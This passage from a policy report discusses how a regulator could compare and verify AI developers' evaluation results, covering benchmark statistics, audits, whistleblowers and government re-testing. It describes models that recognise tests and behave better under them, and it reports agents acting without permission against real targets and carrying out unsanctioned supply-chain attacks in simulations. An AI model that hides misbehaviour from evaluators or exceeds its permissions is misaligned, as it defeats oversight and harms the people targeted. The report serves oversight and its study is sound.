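| All 16 answers in a family | 92.4% | 63.0% | 29.4 points |

An official could call these models equal or very far apart, depending on which row the developers filed. The ranking can also depend on the row. GPT-6.1 Sol scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on single answers (96.1% to 95.6%) but lower when all 16 answers must be right (79.1% to 80.5%). Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

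If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% would give about 70% on the strictest measure, and Opus 5.5's 91.2% would give about 23%. Both scored much higher because their mistakes cluster on particular questions.

The remedy is cheap. If the developer files the number of successes for each task, the office can calculate any version of the score itself. For c successes in n runs, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is:

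1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. A model that solved a task twice in six runs would have a 93% chance of solving it at least once in four, and no chance of solving it all four times. The office can then choose the measure that fits the danger. Any success matters when a hacker can see whether an attack worked, because the hacker will keep trying. Consistency matters more if a company wants to leave a model in charge of something important.

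Selective repeats are harder to correct for. Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 80, with more reasoning, and kept the higher of the two scores. They disclosed this rule, but it can raise a score and never lower it, so a developer that ran everything once would look worse by comparison. The office should ask for the discarded runs as well.

### Questions, graders and human baselines

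A small change to a question can make it much harder. For one spatial puzzle, Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on four versions that people had checked followed the same logic. Fifteen of the models failed the same version, which was answered wrongly in 78 of 108 runs. The other three versions together had only 11 wrong answers. Developers also change the format of whole benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, gave o3 an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test.

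How researchers select questions may accidentally favour one developer. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a panel had got it wrong. By the time they wrote the variants, the panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A question that Google or Anthropic models tended to get wrong therefore had more chances to be kept. OpenAI's models went on to take four of the top six places. Those models may be better, but the selection could have helped them.

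The choice of grader matters least when each question has a short, definite answer. Google's AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the exam, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then checked the answers marked wrong. Fable 5.2 flagged only 3% of these as possibly acceptable, or about 0.3% of all answers. The check covered only the failures, so it could not find wrong answers that Gemini had accepted. Graders disagree more when marking requires judgement. Fable 5.2 classified 19% of the failures as expressing doubt or offering alternatives, while a second AI judge classified 13% that way.

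Refusals need their own scoring rule. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures because the questions are harmless, and this lowers Opus 5.5's score from 67.4% to 63.0% on the strictest measure. On a test about weapons, refusals could be far more common, and the scoring rule could determine the result.

Human baselines vary as much as test scores do, so two developers' results would still be hard to compare if each reported how far its model is from a human expert. On the 315 questions that Kelly and colleagues first considered, people were right 80.3% of the time. They then removed questions that fewer than three of four people had solved, along with some that were unclear, and human accuracy on the remaining 136 was 90.8%. A model that scored 85% would be above the first baseline and below the second.

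ARC-AGI-3 has a similar problem, because a model's gap to humans depends on which human baseline is used. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people, and ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. The benchmark compares the number of moves a model needs with the median among people who completed the level, which excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates from the logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% is about 62 points below the 100% baseline and about 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

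### Model version

The model name on a filing may not identify the version that was tested. ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 in December 2024, and OpenAI confirmed in April 2025 that the released o3 was a different version.

A developer can even redirect an existing model name to a different model. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash while Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. They noticed and left the old model out. A tester who missed the change would have recorded the new model's answers under the old model's name.

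### Differences due to chance

Even two identical tests can produce different scores by luck. Suppose one model gets 62% on 100 questions and another gets 54% on 100 others of the same kind. The gap is 8 points, but its 95% margin of error is about 14:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 100) ≈ 0.136

When a test has too few questions, the model with the lower score could easily be the better one. An office would need roughly 1,570 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between models that score around 50%. Many tests of dangerous abilities are far smaller, and one of Irregular's sets of hacking tasks had only 22. Running the same 100 questions many times would not make up for having too few.

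The margin shrinks if both models answer the same questions and the developers file a result for each question. Suppose only the first model gets 10 of the 100 questions right, only the second gets another 2 right, and the models have the same result on the other 88. The gap is still 8 points, but the margin is now about 7, because the office can't learn which model is better from questions on which they agree. With that much agreement, about 370 shared questions would be enough to detect a 5-point difference.

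An office should never rank models by a difference in scores that is smaller than the margin of error. It should be just as wary of calling two models equal because a small test found no clear difference.

### One prescribed setup, and the objection to it

The most direct way to make results comparable is to require every developer to use the same tools, prompts, budget and number of attempts. ARC Prize, which uses a standard setup, told The Decoder that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

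OpenAI objects that a common setup may understate the performance of a model built for a different one. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning and uses the same two settings in its own products, so a test without them measures a configuration that few customers would use. This is a strong argument, and the rise from 13.3% to 38.3% supports it. A common setup may also favor some models over others. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features available for Claude.

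But if the office accepts only adapted setups, every score will depend on how much work each developer put into the adaptation. Zeng and colleagues got more than twice OpenAI's adapted score from OpenAI's own model, which suggests how large this effect can be.

It is best to ask for both scores. ARC Prize reached the same conclusion in September 2026 and said it would report both from then on, each clearly labeled. The standard score is better for comparing models, while the higher score is a better guide to danger because a criminal can use whatever settings work best.

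Suppose ARC-AGI-3 were a hacking test and the government required strict safeguards for any model that scored above 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 would both escape the requirement on the standard setup. But their higher scores are well above 90%, so both should have the safeguards, whichever is ahead. Many of an official's decisions similarly depend on whether a model has passed a limit, and a precise ranking of developers would add little.

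The office should also ask what the adapted setup contains. If it uses only settings that any customer can switch on, the score fairly represents the product. If the developer wrote special software for the test, the score may still be a good guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve, but ordinary users would not get that performance.

### Shared private questions

A common setup is much less useful if developers choose their own questions. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on its semi-private ones. The semi-private games may be harder, or the model may have seen something like the public ones in training. Either way, a developer that files its public score will appear to have a stronger model than one that files its semi-private score.

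A shared set of private questions would avoid this. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports the best scores only on questions it has not published. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private.

Private questions are difficult for a registry to use, because they have to be run on the developer's model without being disclosed. If the office sends the questions to developers, the questions will not stay private for long. If it runs them through the developer's online service, they still pass through the developer's computers. The safest method is to run the test on a machine that the office controls, but a developer may refuse to let the weights of an unreleased model leave its premises. For most tests, the online service and a promise to delete the logs are probably good enough, since the office would replace some of the questions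 every year anyway.

The office should avoid choosing questions by testing them on only one company's models. If it wants to remove easy questions, it can test them on the same number of models from each major developer.

### A reference model

Prescribed setups will not cover every test, since developers will keep inventing their own. For those tests, the office could name an older model with public weights as a reference and ask each developer to run it through the same test as its new model. The reference model's score would give some idea of how hard each test was.

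In this invented example, two developers file results from different hacking tests:

| | Developer A's test | Developer B's test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 62% | 54% |
| Reference model | 40% | 25% |
| Gain over the reference model | 22 points | 29 points |

Developer A has the higher score, but the reference model did much worse on B's test than on A's, so B's test was probably harder. To allow for this, the office can compare odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On B's test, B's new model has 3.5 times the odds of the reference model. The same multiple on A's test would give B's model a score of about 70%, compared with 62% for A's model.

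With 100 questions in each test, however, the difference of 7 points between the two gains has a margin of error of nearly 19 points. The correction uses four uncertain scores instead of two, so it needs bigger tests to be of much use. If each developer files its results for each question, the margin will usually be smaller, because its two models answered the same questions.

More fundamentally, the method assumes that a hard setup is equally hard for every model. In the ARC-AGI-3 case, Fable 5.2 was ahead on the standard setup and slightly behind on ARC Prize's listed scores. No single correction for difficulty could produce both results. Although a reference model can show that one test was much harder than another, it can't show that a setup suited one developer's model unusually well.

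It is still worth asking developers to test a reference model, because they already have the test running and only need to run a second model through it. The office should also run the reference model on the required tests itself, so that it can recognise a developer whose figure is far from everyone else's. It should keep each reference model for several years and introduce the next one before the old one becomes too weak to get a measurable score on new tests. Developers would run both for a year or so.

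### Linking different benchmarks

Ho and colleagues' scale for comparing models that took different tests goes further. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. The predicted score is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%.

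Suppose one developer files 73% on one benchmark and another files 50% on a benchmark that is one unit harder. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, the two models have the same estimated ability. The office can work out the difference in difficulty only if some models have results on both benchmarks, or if a chain of other benchmarks connects the two. A reference model that every developer runs would supply many of those connections.

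The method suits a registry in some ways, because it can use whatever results developers file. It is good for following progress across the industry and can also pick out odd results. If a model's other scores predict 70% on a benchmark and its developer files 40%, an official has good reason to ask about the setup or deliberate understatement.

A single combined score is a poor basis for a decision about one model. The calculation treats each filed score as a fair measure of the model, so either 70.3% or 100% could have been entered for GPT-6.2 Astra and the result would not have shown that anything was wrong. A single score also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI uses this approach for its own index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score about the same. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared them on tasks from Epoch's own work, and Astra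 averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable. Two models with the same general ability could differ at least as much in their knowledge of viruses.

### Government re-runs

Comparisons are most reliable when one team runs every model itself, because the same people choose the settings, fix the bugs and apply the same rule to refusals. This makes the British institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy much easier to compare than two companies' filings would be.

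A large government could afford a full programme of re-runs, though it would be expensive. At maximum effort, one run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098 on the standard setup and $17,332 on the adapted one. Running 15 such models on both setups would cost about $650,000 for a single benchmark, excluding staff. Time is a bigger difficulty, because testers may have only a few days with a model before its release, as the Opus 5 case showed.

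An office should re-run evaluations only when two filed results would lead to different treatment and officials can't explain the difference from the filings. If one developer's model reaches the threshold for strict safeguards and a rival's falls just short, the rival avoids those safeguards, possibly only because of how it set up its test. Officials will know less than the developer about how to get the best performance from a model, so they should ask for the developer's recommended settings and try those as well as their own.

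### Joint tests

The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and ran several other models through their tests for comparison. *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* reports scores of 32.5% for Sonnet and 35% for OpenAI's o1-preview on a set of 40 public hacking challenges. The difference is one challenge, which is too small to show that o1-preview was better at hacking.

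In 2025, members of the international network of government testing institutes ran a joint exercise on AI agents. They focused on problems of method, such as how an agent's settings affect its results, and did not try to rank the models. This was sensible because a ranking that changed with the settings would have been of little use to them.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety and alignment evaluations on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the findings in August. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but made more false statements. Which company's models did better depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, and a single score would have hidden that judgment. The companies warned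 against treating the results as exact comparisons, partly because each knew its own models much better than the other's.

A registry office could repeat this exercise regularly on a smaller scale by asking each developer to run one of its own tests on a rival's public model. If each model ranked first on its own developer's test but lower on rivals' tests, officials would have good evidence that the tests favoured their makers' models. The rival's model would usually have its safeguards on, so the developer would need to count refusals separately. Some companies' terms of use might also restrict such testing, so the office would have to obtain permission before requiring it.

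## Checking that reported results are true

Comparing two developers' results is useful only if both sets are accurate. A registry office has reason to doubt that they are, because each developer runs its own tests and has a financial stake in the results.

### What a developer gains

A developer wins customers with high scores on useful abilities, such as writing software, and avoids trouble with low scores on dangerous ones, such as helping to design a virus. If reported scores have no regulatory consequences, a high score on a dangerous ability brings the developer little more than bad publicity. But if a score above some limit triggers compulsory safeguards or a delayed release, a few points could be worth millions. Attaching real consequences to the scores in a registry therefore makes them less trustworthy.

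Some skills are both useful and dangerous. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a bank's security team or a criminal, so its developer would like to advertise the skill to customers but play it down to officials. An official can easily check for this by comparing the developer's advertising with its filing. If the company tells customers that its model finds flaws other tools miss, but files poor results on hacking tests, it should explain the discrepancy.

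Officials can also look at how scores are distributed across the industry. If a score of 50% triggers strict safeguards, and many models score between 46% and 49% but hardly any between 50% and 53%, some developers have probably adjusted their tests until their models scored below 50%.

### Four ways a report can mislead

A wrong or misleading result can come from lying, leaving things out, not trying hard or making a mistake. Each leaves different evidence.

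| Problem | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False report | The developer files 40% when the model scored 60% | Original logs, a repeat of the test, or a witness |
| Selective report | The developer runs four tests and files the two with low scores | A complete list of runs, computing records, or an employee who worked on the missing tests |
| Weak testing | The model gets one attempt and no tools | A repeat with more effort, or better results from the developer's own product team |
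| Honest error | A broken tool makes the model fail 30 tasks | A sample of logs, or someone else's recalculation |

Weak testing is the hardest to punish, because every statement in the report may be true. There is also no clear line between weak testing and the innocent differences in method that make developers' scores hard to compare.

Honest errors should sometimes overstate the danger and sometimes understate it. If a developer corrects ten results over two years and all ten originally understated the danger, luck is a poor explanation, since ten fair coin tosses all come up heads only about once in 1,000 tries.

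### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. Their engine software used signs such as steering wheel position and the pattern of speeds to detect laboratory tests. It ran the full emissions controls during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. Volkswagen put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

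Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators then tested the updated cars and found the problem remained. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its models for the following year. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties in the United States.

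The laboratory readings were accurate. An auditor who checked the instruments, arithmetic and paperwork would have found nothing wrong, and the cars would have kept passing laboratory tests. The engineers found the problem by measuring the same cars in conditions that the software did not detect as a test.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone at the company wanting it to. Its developer could then report falsely reassuring results in good faith.

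System cards from 2026 treat models' awareness of being tested as a practical obstacle. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw no serious misbehaviour in early testing, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November, describes more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated.

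Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real sessions, recognises nine tests out of ten, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. In 500 staged scenarios, the developer should expect to see one case of misbehaviour instead of ten, and has a 37% chance of seeing none. An official who read "0 out of 500" would normally conclude that the true rate was below about 0.6%, less than a third of the real figure. Even 50,000 scenarios of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of 0.2%, a tenth of the real rate.

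A bad result is still informative if the model suspected a test, because a model that misbehaves under suspicion of a test is unlikely to behave better without it. For a good result, the office should ask how often the model remarked on being tested, and how it behaved in the runs where it did and didn't. This check is only partial because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The closest the office can get to a test under real conditions is to compare the test results with records of the model's ordinary use inside the company.

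### Trust but verify

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their systems to clear standards and others check the claims independently. A government that takes this approach does not have to do all the testing itself, as it would if it trusted no filings. The report's main instruments are whistleblower protection, third-party evaluations and public sharing of information. It also recommends safe harbours, which legally protect outside evaluators who test a model in good faith.

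The argument for trusting companies is that they have most of the expertise. Ziosi and colleagues add that early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones leave society exposed, so they favour starting with rules that produce evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argues for checking, saying that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions.

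The approach is sound as long as the results are verified. California has no express power to demand the underlying results, and so far it relies much more on trust than on verification. Some of the available checks cost far more than others, so it makes sense to start with the cheap ones.

### Signed statements and penalties

The easiest check is to require a named executive at the company to certify that the report is complete. An executive who has to sign will ask the testing team hard questions before the report goes out. The FRONTIER Act would require signatures from auditors and verifiers, but not from the developer's own executives on a transparency report. Congress could add that requirement in one sentence.

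The U.S. House of Representatives bill forbids a developer to knowingly make an inaccurate statement in a transparency report or "convey a false impression" about anything the report has to cover. A developer that filed two mild results and hid two alarming ones would probably break the second part of this ban. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which protects honest mistakes. The ban does not cover weak testing, because an accurate account of a weak test creates no false impression.

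The ban also applies only to transparency reports, not to the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. A developer that lied in a quarterly summary could still face prosecution under the general federal law against false statements to the government.

Penalties deter only in proportion to the chance of getting caught. At the bill's maximum of $1 million a day, a false report that stood for 100 days would cost the developer $100 million. If the lie let the developer release a model early and earn an extra $50 million, the fine would deter a developer that cared only about profit only if the chance of detection was above 50%. With signatures alone, the chance would be far lower.

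### Raw logs

A log records the questions, the model's answers, the tools it used and the marks it received, and storing it costs very little.

Officials can't read every run, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. If 5% of runs contain a fault, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty run. A sample of five, the number in an EU Model Report, has only a 23% chance. The office must choose the sample itself, because a developer is very unlikely to include runs that make it look bad.

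A dishonest developer could edit or delete logs before the office asks for them. Testing software can make this harder by sending the office a digital fingerprint of each log when the run ends. The fingerprint is a short code, computed from the log, that changes if anyone alters the file. The office would then have a dated list of every run without seeing the contents, and could later ask about any run missing from the report. A developer could still secretly test the model with other software. Logs also cover only the tests that somebody ran, and they do little to expose weak testing beyond showing when the model had few attempts or tools.

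### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who can tell officials about a test that doesn't appear in the filing. According to the facts Volkswagen accepted in its guilty plea, an employee told California's regulators about the company's emissions-cheating software in August 2015, against supervisors' instructions and about two weeks before the company formally admitted to it.

Whistleblower protection costs the government almost nothing until somebody uses it. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report certain dangers or breaches of the law, and it requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a deleted test would have to rely on the state's general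 whistleblower law.

The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers. It creates a confidential channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, which an employee could use, but a false filing isn't such an incident, and nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing the employee. The bill's limits on state law concern what developers disclose, so California's protection for employees would probably survive. Federal protection would still be an easy and obvious addition.

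Nobody can schedule this check, because it depends on staff coming forward. Staff at a fast-growing company may stay silent because they own valuable shares or like their colleagues, and an office that receives no tips can't tell whether there was anything to report.

### Annual audits

An audit costs much more because skilled people have to spend weeks inside the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would have to hire a third party each year to check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer would choose the auditor and could pay it, but the payment could not depend on the findings. Neither could have a financial interest in the other.

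The auditor would have access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needed. The developer could require the auditor to read sensitive material on the premises and could restrict the auditor's notes. The auditor's report would have to describe the audit's method, the developer's internal controls, the auditors' conflicts of interest and any material departure from the framework. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

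The bill is unclear about how much of an audit report the government would see. The audit clause gives the Under Secretary of Commerce a redacted report, while the general redaction clause requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form. Congress should require the unredacted copy, since the redacted passages may explain a doubtful score.

An audit of this kind can catch false and selective reports, at least if the developer's framework commits it to particular tests. It is much worse at catching weak testing, because a developer that promises very little in its framework can keep every promise and receive a clean report.

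### Licensed verifiers

Each very large developer would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would have a broader task than the auditor. It would judge whether the company's framework and actual safeguards were good enough, including for models used internally. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

A body that wanted a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks and methods. The developer would then choose among the licensed bodies. The bill says the developer must "retain" one, which suggests that the developer would also pay. It leaves the rules on funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. A senior member of the verifier's staff would sign each report, certifying that it was accurate and left out nothing material. The report would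 also have to mention any important limit on what the verifier could see.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if:

- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- a change compromised its independence;
- technology made its methods obsolete;
- it failed to meet its obligations under the Act;
- a model it had verified fell short of the required protection.

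A verifier could escape the last ground by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the model fell short because the developer did not carry it out. This is the best part of the design, because it gives a verifier that might stay quiet to please its client a safe alternative to risking its whole business. However, the size of that risk depends on how likely somebody else is to find the weakness.

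Other parts of the bill weaken the incentive. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The bill also forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting anything important but sets no fine for doing so.

The bill does not expressly require a verifier to repeat the evaluations a developer has filed. A verifier could repeat them if its plan included them, and the Under Secretary could make this part of the minimum requirements. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. The wording appears to allow a different licensed body to carry it out, which would be a strong check on a verifier that had been too lenient with the developer.

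### Re-testing by government

Officials who run a test themselves don't have to rely on the developer's account of it, and they can put more effort into elicitation than the developer did. The clearest recent example is the AI Security Institute's work on OpenAI's two Astra models, in which the Institute tested a rating OpenAI had given itself.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model gets a "Critical" cyber rating if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI said at first that it could not rule out this level for Astra. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by early September OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached it.

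Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's simulated network, is relevant to the second route. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can find and exploit its own way through a company network that specialists designed with attacks in mind. The institute built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin.

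| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. The institute reported that on its easier network in April, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

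The setup error let the models reach more internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, although they had no login details, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the test will try starting from outside the network and starting from a foothold separately. Until then, the result is good evidence that the models can take over a well-built network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside.

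The institute reasonably concluded that its results supported the "Critical" rating. Other outside evidence also supports the rating. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of Irregular's sets of hacking tests, and in one set the success rate on the easy challenges rose from 14% to 63%.

But OpenAI had reported a high level of danger, which a developer has the least reason to invent, although a frightening reputation may also impress customers. Re-testing a model that its developer rated harmless would be more valuable. The British result still shows that a government can check such a claim quickly. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November. The institute's findings did not become public until 1 December.

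Government testers can also find problems that a developer's rating doesn't address. In September the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software or services that the real target depends on.

Testing dangerous models is itself risky. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July. In 10 of those runs, AI agents acted without permission on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests, and kept internet access off throughout Zero Energy. A registry office that wants to re-test models needs money for a secure laboratory as well as for testers.

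### What CAISI has published

CAISI's agreements with American developers are voluntary, but it doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights are public. In September 2025 it published results from testing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

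NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The published chart includes margins of error, which many developers' reports leave out. In July, NIST also announced a platform that grades models on data their developers cannot get elsewhere (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

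A government has interests too, so an American office may be more willing to publish bad results about a Chinese model than about an American one. Being open about its methods would help reduce suspicion of such bias. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and had not released it by September.

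### Examiners inside companies

The most expensive check is to station officials at the developer, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. An official at an AI company could watch tests as they ran, see which ones the staff abandoned, and ask an engineer why a model was given only one attempt at a task. This check covers selective reporting, weak testing and unreleased models better than any other.

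METR's October study of research at Anthropic had some of the features of an official examination, but an official examiner would also need a legal right to give the registry office the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Two examiners at each of six companies would cost $3.6 million a year, at $300,000 each including overheads. A national government can easily afford that, but it would find it much harder to recruit 12 people who understand frontier models and will accept a government post. Examiners who spend years at one company may also come to see things as the company does, so the office should rotate them.

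### Captured auditors or missing officials

Critics of private auditing argue that a company that picks and pays its auditor will get the report it wants. A two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, provides strong evidence for this. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, and many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

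The market for AI verifiers could be worse than Gujarat's because it would have few customers. A verifier with four very large developers as clients would lose about a quarter of its income if one left. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report to Congress on how independent the verifiers are and what threatens that independence. The EU's Code goes further on paper by barring outside evaluators who depend financially on the developer.

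Defenders of private auditing reply that governments cannot do the work themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has one of the strongest government testing teams in the world, says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, or roughly 15 a year. Kumar and Manning's upper forecast is that 306 models will be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Most countries have far fewer testers than Britain, and companies can pay testers several times a public salary.

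The capture objection is the stronger of the two because it has a remedy that needs few officials. Private verifiers can do most of the checking if the office assigns them and pays them from a levy on all developers. The office's own testers can then recheck a random sample of filings, along with models that scored just below a limit. If they rechecked one filing in eight, a developer filing four times a year would have an 80% chance of at least one recheck within three years.

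The FRONTIER Act would need a small but important change to allow this, since it requires developers to hire their own verifier. Until Congress made that change, the Under Secretary could instead use the power to order extra assessments, and send a second verifier, without warning, to a few developers each year.

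## Keeping the results secure and deciding who may see them

An office that checks filings properly will hold test logs, working attacks and facts about unreleased models, which criminals, foreign governments and rival developers would all want. But most of a typical evaluation report is harmless, and outsiders can do useful work with it, so the office needs a rule for who may see each part.

### What disclosure would harm

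Publishing some technical details would endanger the public, such as a jailbreak that still works, an unpatched software flaw that a model discovered, or a model's correct answers about growing a virus. Disclosing trade secrets, such as training methods, elicitation techniques and release plans, would mainly harm the developer. Test questions lose their value once people know them. Most of what remains, including scores, margins of error, human baselines and conclusions, can safely be public.

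Two facts that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. If a report says that a model gives expert virology advice with its safeguards off, and that the red team got past those safeguards in six hours, an attacker learns that six hours of work could be enough to get that advice. The office should publish the first fact and hold back the second until the developer has fixed the weakness.

Some information also has to stay secret longer than the rest. Release plans are secret only until the day of release, and test questions only until the office retires them. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus may never be safe to publish. Every item the office withholds should therefore have a review date, or a note explaining why it has none.

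### Access to one report

Four levels of access would be enough for most filings: the public, vetted outsiders, registry staff, and a few named specialists with security clearance. Vetted outsiders are independent experts and safety staff at other developers who have signed confidentiality agreements. The table applies these levels to our earlier example, an invented report on a virology test. In this version, the developer also supplied its logs and a red-teaming record.

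| Item | Widest audience at first | Reason | When access could widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, margins of error, refusals and expert baseline | Public | They show what the model can do, without showing anyone how to do it | – |
| Thresholds and conclusion | Public | Outsiders need them to check the developer's reasoning | – |
| One sample question, without the name of the virus | Public | It shows how hard the test was | – |
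| Result for each question, by number only | Vetted outsiders | They can recalculate the score, but a breakdown by topic could guide a misuser | When better public models exist |
| Prompts and elicitation method | Registry office | Rivals could copy them, and misusers could get better answers | When the method is out of date |
| Hours the red team needed to find a jailbreak | Registry office | An attacker could tell whether an attempt was worthwhile | After the fix |
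| The jailbreak itself | Named specialists, and any developer whose model shares the weakness | Anyone could use it | After every affected developer has a fix |
| The other 299 questions and the answer key | Named specialists | A leak would spoil the test, and the key is expert advice in itself | Possibly never |
| Logs of answers with safeguards off | Named specialists | They contain the advice that the safeguards exist to block | Possibly never |

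For items that the public cannot see, an independent body can confirm that the developer disclosed them to it, as the STREAM standard suggests.

### The legal tools

A developer will write more frankly if a rival cannot obtain its filing through a freedom-of-information request, so laws that require confidential filings usually exempt them from such requests. In published documents, developers usually protect sensitive information by redacting it and stating why. If the office also receives a full copy, officials can check that the stated reason is genuine.

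The California Legislature exempted incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the state's Public Records Act. California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify such a limit, and they argued that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows. But the developer keeps the full text, so the state has no routine way to check the justification. An earlier California bill that failed, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have given the attorney general access to each developer's unredacted safety protocol.

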